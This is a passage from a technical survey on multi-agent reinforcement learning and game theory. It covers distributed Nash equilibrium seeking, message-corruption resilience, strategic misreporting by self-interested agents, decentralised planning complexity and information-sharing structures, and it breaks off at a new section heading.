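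Their own method recovers the attack-free result exactly, but against a weaker attacker. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which forward them one hop further, and the recipient compares the copies that arrive by different routes. If an attacker can corrupt at most $F$ transmissions per step, two agents that rely on each other's messages need $r>2F$ separate routes of at most two hops, and the recipient accepts a value only if at least $r-F$ copies match. The corrupted copies are then too few to be accepted, and enough genuine ones remain.

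To withstand one corrupted transmission, two agents need three routes between them, and the receiver needs two matching copies of a message. In a fully connected group of four, each pair has three routes, one direct and two through the other agents. In a group of three, each pair has at most two, so the resource users could not use the method even if they were all connected. In larger networks, the pairs that rely on each other must together connect the whole group. Every other pair must have at most $r-2F-1$ routes, so that an attacker cannot make one agent accept the other's messages but not the reverse. Designers can check these conditions in polynomial time. The convergence proof covers linear critics, but Lee and Panagou demonstrate the method with nonlinear ones on robots that learn to move in formation.

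The proof assumes that every agent is honest and that only the links are under attack. Comparing copies of a message cannot expose an agent that overstates its reward by 1%, because all the copies agree.

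## Finding a Nash equilibrium over a communication network

Users who each pursue their own payoff also have reason to exchange messages, because each user's best draw depends on what the others draw. In many networks, a player can't see all the others' actions directly. Under partial-decision information, each player knows its own payoff function but learns about the others' actions only from its neighbours. *Equilibrium seeking in games under partial-decision information* (Bianchi, 2023) also assumes that players can't measure their own payoffs along the way. The three resource users could work out total use from what they earn, so to meet this assumption, suppose they settle their draws by message before anyone takes anything.

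### The basic algorithm

Methods for reaching an equilibrium in this setting are called distributed Nash equilibrium seeking. Ye and Hu (2016), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking by A Consensus Based Approach*, gave one for general payoffs. Player $i$ keeps an estimate $y_{ij}$ of every player $j$'s action. Their version runs in continuous time; in rounds, it has two steps:

1. The player moves its estimates towards its neighbours' estimates and, where $j$ is itself a neighbour, towards $j$'s actual action:
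$$y_{ij} \leftarrow y_{ij} + \varepsilon\Bigl[\sum_k a_{ik}\,(y_{kj}-y_{ij}) + a_{ij}\,(x_j-y_{ij})\Bigr],$$
where $a_{ik}$ is 1 if $i$ and $k$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise.
2. It moves its own action along the slope of its own payoff, calculated as if its estimates were correct:
$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \eta\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(y_i).$$

In the first step, each player acts as a leader whose true action reaches its neighbours and spreads from there, so on a connected network the estimates can settle only at the true actions. The second step is the gradient rule for players with full information, with estimates in place of actions. Once actions and estimates stop changing, the slope of each player's payoff with respect to its own action must therefore be zero at the true actions. If each payoff is concave in the player's own action, these actions form a Nash equilibrium.

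Dian Gadjov and Lacra Pavel (2018) developed a variant in which each player's estimate of its own action is the action itself, and the action also moves toward its neighbours' estimates of it. This added movement stops once those estimates are correct, so it does not change where play settles. *Dynamic NE Seeking for Multi-Integrator Networked Agents with Disturbance Rejection* (Romano and Pavel, 2019) extends the variant to agents pushed off course by outside forces such as wind.

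Some games need much smaller messages. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2016), in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, consider payoffs that depend only on a player's own action and the total, as in the resource game. Each user then needs only one estimate, $v_i$, of the average draw, which starts at its own draw. In every round, it averages this estimate with its neighbours', changes its draw and corrects the estimate for the change:

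$$\hat v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}v_j, \qquad x_i' = x_i + \eta\,(12 - x_i - 3\hat v_i), \qquad v_i' = \hat v_i + x_i' - x_i.$$

The last formula is the correction used to track a changing average. It keeps the mean of the estimates equal to the mean draw, provided the weights are doubly stochastic.

### Three users on a line

Suppose the users plan to draw 3, 2 and 1, communicate along a line with weights of 1/3 on each link, and use a step size of 0.1. After averaging, their estimates of the mean draw are 8/3, 2 and 4/3, so they estimate total use at 8, 6 and 4. The third user's slope is $12-1-4=7$, so it raises its draw to $1+0.1\times 7=1.7$. The table continues from there.

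| Rounds completed | Planned draws | Each user's estimate of total use | True total | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 | 3.10, 2.40, 1.70 | 7.93, 7.20, 6.47 | 7.20 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 3.20, 2.64, 2.08 | 8.12, 7.92, 7.72 | 7.92 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 3.26, 2.78, 2.30 | 8.34, 8.35, 8.37 | 8.35 | 30.5 |
| 20 | 3.16, 3.00, 2.84 | 8.93, 9.00, 9.07 | 9.00 | 27.0 |

Each user's draw converges to 3, the same equilibrium as under full information. The total draw also follows the same path as under full information, because the users' errors in estimating it cancel out. Only the differences between users' draws shrink more slowly, by about 6% per round in the long run instead of 10%.

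The users began at a joint optimum, but their combined payoff fell from 36 to 27 as their estimates improved. They could have used the same messages to keep it at 36. If each had followed the slope of the total payoff, $12 - 2X$, with the same kind of estimate in place of $X$, total use would have stayed at 6 and their draws would have settled at about 2.45, 2 and 1.55.

### Conditions for convergence

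The network must be connected, at least over time. If the third user had no link at all and each side kept believing that the other drew nothing, the basic algorithm would lead the first two users to draw 4 each and the third to draw 6. Total use would then be 14, more than the resource holds. Koshal and colleagues allow links to change between rounds, provided the links that appear within every block of a fixed number of rounds together connect everyone. They also give a gossip version, in which one random pair of neighbours at a time exchanges estimates and updates.

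The usual condition on payoffs is strong monotonicity. Let $F(x)$ list the players' slopes at the joint action $x$. The game is strongly monotone if, for some $m>0$ and all joint actions $x$ and $z$,

$$(x-z)^\top\bigl(F(x)-F(z)\bigr) \le -m\,\lVert x-z\rVert^2.$$

Roughly, if the players move away from the equilibrium, their slopes change in a way that, taken together, moves them back toward it. The resource game satisfies this condition with $m=1$, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $M$ from the full-information case. It narrowly fails a simpler test that Ye and Hu also use, which requires each player's own action to affect its slope more than all the other players' actions combined. In this game, a player's own action has an effect of 2, and the other two players' actions have an effect of 1 each.

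Without strong monotonicity, there may be several equilibria, and the players' starting point can affect where they end up. In the earlier game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, gradient steps fail to converge even when both players have full information, so better estimates would not help.

With partial information, players' estimates must also track actions quickly enough. Suppose two players have payoffs $-x^2/2-3xy$ and $-y^2/2+3xy$. This game is strongly monotone, and in continuous time players who see each other's actions always converge to zero. Now suppose each player sees only an estimate of the other's action, which it corrects at a rate of $c$ times its error. With $c=1$ play spirals outwards, and with $c=10$ it converges. As Bianchi describes, the underlying difficulty is that a game can lose its monotonicity when estimates replace actions.

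The two standard remedies are to make the action steps small relative to the averaging, as Ye and Hu do, or to shrink them over time, as Koshal and colleagues do. Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, instead pull neighbours' estimates together more strongly, and a poorly connected network needs a stronger pull. They note that Gadjov and Pavel's version has no way to adjust this strength, so it needs an extra condition on the network.

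These methods are slow because they take small steps. They also require each of 1,000 players to store and send 1,000 estimates, unless the payoffs depend only on a total of the players' actions. In Bianchi's method, each player solves a small optimisation problem in every round instead of taking one gradient step. The theory then allows larger steps, and in simulations the method needed less communication and, more surprisingly, less computation overall. Bianchi also shows how players can skip estimates of actions that don't affect them.

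### Unknown dynamics

A drone can't move instantly to a chosen position, and its owner may not know exactly how it responds to commands. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* removes the need for a model of that response. Each agent applies varied commands in an offline experiment, records its own noisy response and computes a controller from the data by convex optimisation. If the computation succeeds for every agent and the equilibrium is unique, the agents provably converge to it. They still have to know their own costs and the pattern of any disturbance, such as the frequencies of the wind. Strong interactions between agents make the computation more likely to fail.

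In the main simulation, each of six drones had the objective of being near its own target and near the others, at a common altitude of 30 metres. Controllers computed from 50 samples brought them to the equilibrium about as well as controllers based on the exact model. Without the exchange of estimates, the drones' errors about one another persisted and they missed the equilibrium.

These examples show why the paper warns that this exchange "should not be interpreted as a standard consensus protocol." The drones came to agree on where each of them was, but they finished in different places. The resource users end at equal draws only because their payoffs are identical. If the first user had to pay 2 per unit, the same procedure would lead to draws of 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5.

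### Shared limits

Players may also share a limit, such as the capacity of a power line. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its action within the limits that the others' actions leave it. Older methods satisfy the limits once they converge but may break them before then. Meng and colleagues prevent this with a control barrier function, which slows the players as they approach a limit. For example, if total use $X$ may not exceed 8, the rule could let $X$ rise by at most $2(8-X)$ per unit of time, which is 2 when $X=7$ and 0.2 when $X=7.9$.

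They prove that players who start within the limits stay within them and converge to an equilibrium, even when each player only has estimates of the others' actions. The proofs cover linear limits and continuous time. In a simulated market with four firms, an older method briefly exceeded a capacity limit, but their method did not.

A limit can also make up for misaligned incentives. If the three users may draw at most 6 in total, every division of the 6 is an equilibrium, because each user would like to draw more but isn't allowed to. Meng and colleagues' method selects the equilibrium in which all players face the same implicit price for the limited resource. Each of the three users then draws 2 at a price of 4 per unit, which is also the fee a central controller would charge. But somebody has to know that 6 is the right limit and enforce it.

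### Payoffs estimated from samples

A player may know its payoff only as an average over many scenarios, such as past days of electricity demand. Calculating the payoff's slope for every scenario before each step takes a lot of computation, so players often use one randomly chosen scenario per step. In *Random Reshuffling-Based Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each player shuffles its scenarios and uses each one once before shuffling again.

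Suppose a player is at equilibrium and its two scenarios give slopes of 1 and −1. If it picks a scenario independently at random for each of two steps, half the time it picks the same one twice and moves away from equilibrium. With shuffling, it uses each scenario once and the two steps cancel. In general they cancel only approximately, because the player moves between steps. Hu and colleagues prove that with a constant step size the long-run mean squared error is at most proportional to the square of the step size, and that with suitably shrinking steps it goes to zero.

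They simulated 20 companies that schedule electric-vehicle charging over 24 periods. Each company had 128 scenarios, and the companies communicated around a ring. The final squared error averaged about $2.2\times10^{-8}$ with shuffling and $4.8\times10^{-5}$ with independent picks, which is about 2,200 times as large. The companies' estimates of one another were somewhat less accurate with shuffling, so the gain came from the sampling rather than from better communication.

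### Games between clusters

Agents may cooperate within a group while the groups compete, as robots owned by rival warehouse firms might. In a multi-cluster game, each cluster maximises the sum of its members' payoffs, and in equilibrium no cluster can raise its sum by changing its members' actions. Ye, Hu and Frank Lewis call these N-coalition games. The game becomes a cooperative problem if all agents belong to one cluster, and an ordinary non-cooperative game if every cluster has only one agent.

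Members need two kinds of information. Like any player, they need estimates of the actions that affect them. They also need to know how their own action affects their teammates' payoffs. Suppose the first two users form a cluster and everyone draws 3. The first user's own payoff has a slope of zero in its draw, but each extra unit it takes costs its teammate 3. The slope for the cluster is

$$(12-X-x_1) - x_2 = -3,$$

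so the first user should draw less. If teammates know only their own payoff functions, they can find this sum by gradient tracking. Each member averages its estimate of the cluster's slope with its teammates' and adds any change in its own part, just as agents track a changing average. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020s method of this type that converges at a steady geometric rate under partial-decision information.

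The pair ends at 4 units in total, as does the third user. In this game each cluster acts like one large user, so the total payoff depends only on the number of clusters: 36 with one, 32 with two and 27 with three. Six users in two clusters would also earn 32 in total, compared with about 17.6 if they all acted separately. Cooperating within a cluster does not always benefit its members. The pair would earn more by splitting up, as in the example of binding agreements.

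### Lying to neighbours

These methods assume that players who care only about their own payoffs still send honest messages. The resource users have the same reason to exaggerate as in the game with cheap talk.

In Koshal and colleagues' algorithm, a user can mislead the others with one false correction. Suppose the first user once adds 6 to its estimate $v_1$, then follows the protocol but privately subtracts 6 from its estimate of total use when choosing its own draw. Averaging preserves the extra 6, so the other two permanently overestimate total use by 6. The draws settle at 6, 0 and 0, and the first user earns 36.

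The others can do the same. If user $i$ adds $b_i$ and the other two add $C$ between them, user $i$ ends with

$$\Bigl(3+\frac{b_i}{2}\Bigr)^2-\frac{C^2}{4},$$

as long as nobody's draw has fallen to zero. This rises with $b_i$ whatever the others do. If all three add 2, they happen to end at the joint optimum of 2 each, but each would gain by adding more. If all three add 6, everyone draws nothing.

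A user can also gain without sending a false message. If the first user announces a draw of 6 and sticks to it, the other two respond by drawing 2 each. The first user then earns 12 instead of 9, and the others earn 4 each. To reach the equilibrium, players must therefore follow the rule for changing their actions as well as send honest messages.

Koshal and colleagues justify gradient steps partly by pointing to engineered systems, where a designer chooses the protocol. But when the agents have separate owners, which is when a Nash equilibrium is most relevant, the designer can't ensure honesty.

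Users can sometimes detect a lie after they have drawn. If the first user adds 4 to its report, the draws are 5, 1 and 1. The other two expect 1 unit to remain but can tell from their payoffs that 5 remain, so they learn that something is wrong, though not who caused it. If the first user adds 6, the other two draw nothing, so they earn nothing whatever the remainder is and learn nothing from their payoffs. Lee and Panagou's comparison of message copies does not help, because the report is already false at its source. Neighbours who can observe one another's actions directly, as robots with cameras might, can check reports more reliably.

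Fines can deter lying if a court can compare reports with actual draws. The threat of drawing 3 each in later rounds supported the agreement to draw 2, but it doesn't deter lying here, because honest users end up drawing 3 each anyway.

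## Planning and learning when information is shared partly or late

Agents who all receive the same payoff have no reason to lie to one another, but they may have to act before their messages arrive. The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a Markov game in which all agents receive one reward, $R(s,a)$, and none of them necessarily sees the state. Instead, each agent $i$ gets its own observation $o^i_t$ in every round, and its policy turns everything it has observed so far into an action:

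$$a^i_t = \pi^i(o^i_1,\dots,o^i_t).$$

The aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward over $T$ rounds. A single planner may know the whole model and design all the policies beforehand, as in centralised training with decentralised execution. Designing them is difficult because each policy can use only what its own agent will know.

### Why separate observations make planning so hard

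*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) represents a policy as a tree that branches on every possible observation. Suppose two agents each receive one of two observations per round and then choose one of two actions. There are 16 pairs of policies to compare for one round, 4,096 for two, about 268 million for three, and about $10^{18}$ for four, so each extra round more than squares the number.

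Some methods are better than checking every pair, but none can avoid the problem in the worst case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares three planning problems with a limited number of rounds. The result dates from the early 2000s, with a journal version in 2002.

| Who decides, and what they see | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
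|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Provably more than polynomial, and probably doubly exponential |

Exponential time roughly multiplies by a fixed factor each time the problem grows by one unit. In doubly exponential time, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as it does in the count of policy pairs above. NEXP-complete problems, in the bottom row, have been proved to have no polynomial-time solution. Most computer scientists believe the same is true of PSPACE-complete problems, in the middle row, but nobody had proved it when Bernstein and colleagues wrote.

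The argument uses a tiling puzzle in which neighbouring tiles on a huge grid must match. The environment shows each agent a randomly chosen position, and the agent names a tile for it. The team pays a penalty if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling, for example because they are adjacent and don't match. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both have memorised the same complete tiling. Finding perfect policies therefore means solving the whole puzzle. If the agents could compare positions first, they would only have to find two tiles that fit together.

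Many practical problems are easier than this. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of problem that range from P to NEXP, and give polynomial-time algorithms for two useful classes of goal-oriented tasks. They also find that communication does not change the worst-case complexity of any class they consider, though it can improve the agents' results.

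### Three classes of information structure

Control theorists explain much of this difficulty by asking who influences whom and what each decision-maker knows. They treat an agent at two different times as two decision-makers, and they divide information structures into three classes.

- In a classical structure, whoever acts later knows everything that earlier decision-makers knew. A central controller that never forgets is an example.
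- In a quasi-classical or partially nested structure, this has to hold only where there is influence. If one agent's action can affect what another later observes, the other must know everything the first one knew when it acted.
- In a non-classical structure, some agent can influence another that does not know what the first one knew.

A variant of the resource game can fall into either of the last two classes. Suppose the size of the resource is 6 in dry rounds and 18 in wet ones, so it is still 12 on average. Each round is the same type as the one before with probability 0.9. Only the first user has a gauge that shows the current size, and all three want to maximise their total payoff. They are paid at the end, so their earnings don't reveal the size during the game.

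If the first user reports each reading one round late, the structure is quasi-classical, because nobody's draw affects the size of the resource or what anyone else observes. If the other two users instead see the first user's previous draw but never the reading behind it, the structure is non-classical, because the first user's draw affects what they learn.

They might then infer from a draw of 0 that the last round was dry, but only if the first user's rule is to draw less in dry rounds. If its rule were to draw 2 every time, they would learn nothing. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, give this dependence as a reason why ordinary dynamic programming fails with several controllers. The method works backwards from the last round to find the best action for each situation. It requires that the value of a situation not depend on the rules that led to it, but here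 what an agent can infer from what it sees depends on the others' rules.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

For linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, a partially nested structure guarantees that some optimal rule is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the observations. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave an example with a non-classical structure and only two decisions in which no affine rule is optimal.

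The state starts at a random value $x_0$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and can add $u_1$, but pays for doing so. The second controller can subtract any amount $u_2$ for free, but it sees only $y = x_0+u_1+v$, where the noise $v$ has a standard deviation of 1. Together they want to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[0.04\,u_1^2 + (x_0+u_1-u_2)^2\bigr].$$

If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate the state from a noisy reading, and the expected cost is $25/26$, or about 0.962. The best affine rules only reduce it to 0.960.

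The controllers do much better with a very different rule, in which the first moves the state to 5 if $x_0$ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second can then infer the state from the sign of $y$, because noise changes that sign less than once in a million times. The total cost is about 0.404, nearly all of it from the first controller's moves. Numerical searches have since found rules with more than two levels that reduce the total cost to about 0.167.

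The first controller's action changes the state and also gives the second controller information about where the state is. This double role makes the problem hard even though it has only two steps. Under the best affine rules, neither controller can lower the cost by changing its own rule alone, so a method that improves one rule at a time can stop there. These rules are a poor Nash equilibrium of a game in which both players have identical payoffs. If the second controller could also see $x_0$, the first would do nothing, the second would subtract $x_0$, and the cost would be zero.

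### The common-information method

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to use dynamic programming despite these difficulties. They divide what each agent knows into common information, which every agent has, and private information. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information. Because it lacks the agents' private information, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might privately know.

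For example, two controllers each see one common bit and one private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each controller can see four combinations of bits, so it has $2^4=16$ possible rules, which makes 256 pairs of rules to check. The coordinator considers each value of the common bit separately. For each value, a controller has four possible rules for its private bit, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator checks 32 pairs in total instead of 256.

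Over several rounds, the method works as follows:

1. The coordinator forms a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over the state and everyone's private information, given the common information and its own earlier prescriptions.
2. It chooses a prescription $g^i$ for each agent.
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information $p^i_t$ and acts.
4. The agents add some of their information to the common pool by a fixed protocol, and the coordinator updates its belief.

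The coordinator is a single decision-maker with partial observations, so it can find the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last round:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{g^1,\dots,g^n}\mathbb{E}\bigl[R\bigl(s_t, g^1(p^1_t),\dots,g^n(p^n_t)\bigr) + V_{t+1}(b_{t+1}) \,\big|\, b_t=b\bigr].$$

The agents can act without an actual coordinator. Each has the common information, so each can work out the same prescriptions and follow its own, provided they all break ties in the same way. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every set of policies in the original problem has an equivalent strategy for the coordinator, and vice versa.

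The method also handles actions that signal private information. The coordinator chose the earlier prescriptions, so it can interpret the resulting actions. If it told the first resource user to draw 0 in dry rounds and 2 in wet ones, it can infer the state from the draw. The drawback is that the coordinator must choose among functions from private observations to actions, instead of among the actions themselves. An agent with 10 possible private observations and 13 possible draws has $13^{10}$ such prescriptions, or about 138 billion.

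### One-step delayed sharing for the three users

Mahajan and Mannan distinguish complete sharing, sharing with a delay of $k$ steps, periodic sharing every $k$ steps, and no sharing. In the variant with a gauge, suppose information is shared with a delay of one step and the first user's pump can draw at most 2 units. Without this limit on the pump, the first user could correct the total alone, and the others would not need the gauge reading.

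The ideal total draw is half the resource, 3 units in a dry round and 9 in a wet one. Missing the ideal by $d$ units lowers the total payoff by $d^2$. Let $q$ be the probability that the current round is wet, given what all three users know. The coordinator's best prescription for the first user is to draw 0 if the gauge shows 6 and 2 if it shows 18. The other two have no private information, so the coordinator simply gives them a combined draw $Y$. The expected loss is

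$$(1-q)(Y-3)^2 + q\,(7-Y)^2,$$

which is smallest at $Y = 3+4q$ and then equals $16q(1-q)$.

After a wet round, $q$ is 0.9 and the two users without a gauge draw 3.3 each. After a dry round, $q$ is 0.1 and they draw 1.7 each. The expected loss is 1.44 in both cases. Longer delays make the reading less informative about the current round and move $q$ closer to 1/2.

| When the others learn the gauge reading | Average total payoff |
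|---|---|
| Before drawing | 45 |
| One round late | 43.56 |
| Two rounds late | 42.64 |
| Three rounds late | 42.05 |
| Never | 41 |

This example needs no backward calculation because the users' draws don't affect later rounds. If the unused stock carried over, the coordinator would also have to weigh each prescription's effect on the next round's stock.

### When sharing makes planning and learning feasible

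The common-information method turns a problem with many agents into one with a single coordinator, but that problem can still be very large. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, show that when agents forget nothing and so accumulate information every round, the number of possible common histories times the number of possible private histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. This holds whatever the agents share, because sharing only moves information from the private histories to the common history.

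Their solution is to let the agents forget old common information. This is safe under a condition called observability, because the agents then learn so much about the state from recent observations that older ones hardly matter. Observability requires that any two different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations, and a constant $\omega$ measures how different. For a sensor that reports the true state with probability $\omega$ and a random one otherwise, the constant is $\omega$.

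Finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if observations are informative but there is no helpful sharing, or if there is sharing but observations are uninformative. Liu and Zhang prove that when both conditions hold, one can be found in quasi-polynomial time for five common forms of sharing. These include immediate sharing of everything, sharing with a one-step delay, and sharing with a longer fixed delay when actions don't affect the state, as in the example with the gauge. In all five, what can be inferred from the common information about the state and the agents' private information does not depend on the policies the agents used before.

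Agents can also learn without knowing the model. The time and the number of samples are then at most

$$(AO)^{C\omega^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\omega\epsilon}}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $A$, $O$ and $S$ are the numbers of joint actions, joint observations and states, $H$ is the number of rounds, $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $C$ is a constant. This is far better than doubly exponential, but it is not a practical running time. Halving $\omega$ makes the exponent more than 16 times as large. The base also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

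The guarantee covers Nash equilibria when agents share a payoff or have exactly opposed ones, and correlated equilibria otherwise. For a team, an equilibrium may be a poor result, as Witsenhausen's affine rules showed. To find the joint optimum, the coordinator has to choose the best combination of prescriptions in every round, and this step alone is NP-hard with two agents. NP-hard problems have no known polynomial-time solution. Liu and Zhang give three conditions under which the step becomes easy:

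- Only one agent at a time affects the state, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent.
- The agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything the agent below it knows.
- The problem splits into separate states, observations and rewards for each agent.

The gauge example satisfies the second condition because the first user knows everything the others know. One-step delayed sharing in general meets none of the three conditions, and Liu and Zhang's result for the joint optimum under such sharing assumes that the problem splits into separate parts.

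### Learning what to communicate

In the models discussed so far, a fixed protocol determines what agents share. In learning-to-communicate problems, agents also choose what to send, and the team maximises its reward minus a penalty for communication. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem for agents that already share some information through a fixed protocol and can choose to share more.

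If the structure is non-classical before the extra messages, the problem is PSPACE-hard, even with informative observations. When messages are heavily penalized, agents will send few of them, and the structure stays non-classical. Starting with a quasi-classical structure does not guarantee tractability either, because the extra messages can make it non-classical. Liu and colleagues add three conditions and show that the problem can become intractable if any one of them fails.

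The first condition is that agents decide what to send from common information alone. The first resource user could send its reading every third round, but not only in dry rounds, because its silence would then convey information. Finding the best code of this kind is NP-hard. The second condition is that agents never share actions that have no effect on the state. The earlier case in which two users saw the first user's draw but not its reading breaks this condition. The third condition is that any change an agent causes in the state must be detectable from the other agents' combined observations.

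Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues convert the problem into one that the common-information method can handle. They split every round into a communication step and an action step, and add some past actions to the common information. The coordinator's choice of prescriptions in each round must still be tractable, which in most of their examples requires conditions like those of Liu and Zhang. Planning and learning then take quasi-polynomial time.

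They tested the method on two small benchmarks with 20 random seeds each. In Dectiger, two agents must work out from noisy sounds which of two doors hides a tiger. In Grid3x3, two robots move on a grid of nine squares and try to meet. All agents shared their information one step late without penalty, and could share some of it sooner at a communication cost. The table gives average reward minus this cost.

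| Task and number of rounds | One-step delay only | Cost 0.1 per item | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Everything shared at once, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dectiger, 10 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3, 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid3x3, 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Lower penalties for sending messages led to better results in both tasks, and at a penalty of 0.1 messages were of little or no use. The last figure for Grid3x3 is odd because agents who shared everything earned less in 10 rounds than in 4, although rewards are never negative and they could have played the first four rounds the same way. They also did worse than agents with less information. The best possible policy cannot do worse with more rounds or more information, so the algorithm must have failed to find a good one. Liu and colleagues conclude that communication helps, which fits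 the Dectiger results better than the longer Grid3x3 runs.

### Players with separate payoffs

The common-information method extends to games if each player has its own imaginary coordinator. All the coordinators see the same common information, and each chooses a prescription for its own player to maximise that player's payoff. Because the coordinators all have the same information, one can solve their game by working backwards and finding an equilibrium in prescriptions at each step. Nayyar and co-authors developed this approach in 2013, and Liu and Zhang build on it.

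A team's coordinator knows which prescriptions the agents followed, but a player in a game may secretly follow a different one, which would lead the others to draw the wrong conclusions from what they see. For games, the approach therefore also assumes that beliefs based on common information do not depend on earlier strategies. Beliefs based on honest reports of gauge readings satisfy this assumption, but beliefs that users form from one another's actions generally do not.

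Li, Qi and Ding (2026), in *Noncooperative Game in Multi-controller System under Delayed and Asymmetric Information*, study two controllers of one linear system, each with its own quadratic cost. Both receive measurements one step late. The second also receives the first's past measurements and controls, but sends nothing back. Li and colleagues split the second controller's action into a part that the first could predict and a remainder, and derive explicit formulas for what they describe as the unique Nash equilibrium in linear strategies. They conclude that a controller's cost falls when it gets more information. In their example, giving the first controller the second's information lowers the first's cost from 27.3 to 24.5 and the second's from 28.6 to 25.2.

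The derivation is seriously flawed because it sets the predictable part of the second controller's action to minimise the first controller's cost. In a Nash equilibrium, the second controller would choose its whole action to minimise its own cost. The numerical example does not expose the problem because both controllers have the same weights on the state and on each control. This makes them almost a team, and for a team the conclusion about information is correct.

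### When more information hurts

Leaving aside the resources used for communication and computation, extra information can never lower the best result a team can achieve, because the agents can agree to ignore it and follow any policy they had before. A player in a game can also ignore information, but the other players know that it has the information and may change their behaviour.

Suppose each resource user now maximises its own payoff, the first user's pump has no limit, and rounds are independent. If nobody knows whether the resource's size is 6 or 18, each user draws 3 and expects a payoff of 9. If only the first user knows, the others still draw 3 each. The first user draws half of what they leave, which is nothing in a dry round and 6 in a wet one, and earns 18 on average. If everyone knows, each draws a quarter of the resource.

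| Who knows the size before drawing | Expected payoffs in equilibrium | Sum | Sum if all maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9, 9, 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Only the first user | 18, 9, 9 | 36 | 45 |
| All three | 11.25, 11.25, 11.25 | 33.75 | 45 |

When the first user shares its reading, its payoff falls from 18 to 11.25, and the sum of payoffs falls too. The other two users gain, so they would want the reading, but the first user would withhold it or lie about it.

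Information can also leave every player worse off. Suppose the resource always has size 12, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another. This works like the earlier discount factor of 0.9, so the agreement to draw 2 each is self-enforcing and is worth 120 to each user. If somebody announces at the start which round will be the last, the agreement fails, and each user draws 3 in every round and expects only 90. Ignoring the announcement would not help a user, because it would know that the other two had heard it.

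## Experiments that compare the three arrangements

More information and central control can't lower the best result a team could achieve, but agents that learn from limited experience may never find that result. Researchers have compared the arrangements experimentally since the early 1990s. Most tests give all agents a shared task, so they vary communication and control but not incentives.

### Early comparisons

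In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent Versus Cooperative Agents*, Tan (1993) had Q-learning hunters chase prey on a grid. He kept the number of hunters the same and varied whether they shared current observations, records of past episodes or learned policies. Sharing episodes or policies made the hunters learn faster but required more communication. Sharing observations helped only if the hunter receiving them could use them efficiently. In tasks that required joint effort, cooperating hunters could do much better than independent ones, though they sometimes learned slowly at first.

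In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) compared independent learners with joint-action learners in small repeated games with a common payoff. In one of these games, the agents receive a penalty $k \le 0$ when one aims for one of the two best outcomes and the other aims for the second.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
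|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays A** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **First agent plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **First agent plays C** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Suppose $k=-10$ and the partner is equally likely to play A, B or C. An independent learner receives 0 on average from A and about 0.67 from B, so it comes to prefer B. A joint-action learner learns that A yields 10, 0 or −10 depending on the partner's action. But when it chooses an action, it weights those payoffs by how often the partner has played each action, which gives the same average of 0. It prefers B too, and both agents can end up with 2 instead of 10.

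Claus and Boutilier found that the two kinds of learner often performed much alike, and that larger penalties made them less likely to reach an optimum. They also introduced the climbing game, on which VDN and QMIX failed. Learners that start at its payoff of 5 can raise it to 6 and then 7 by switching actions one at a time, but to reach 11 both would have to switch at once.

### Independent learning with neural networks

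Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same update rule as MAPPO, but replaces the central critic with a separate critic for each agent that sees only that agent's observations. Comparing the two isolates the effect of central information during training. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO did as well as or better than leading methods with central training on StarCraft battles, then the standard cooperative benchmark. They suggested that IPPO copes well with changes in other agents' behaviour. A year later, Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO often matched or beat more complicated methods on four benchmarks.

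Independent learners have more trouble when agents have both allies and opponents. In tests on such games, they learned to perform well individually, but not to cooperate with allies or compete with opponents.

Bolliger and colleagues compared networked learners with non-cooperative and cooperative ones, but the agents in their landmark task all shared one reward, so the results provide little evidence about networks whose agents have private rewards.

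### Predators and prey

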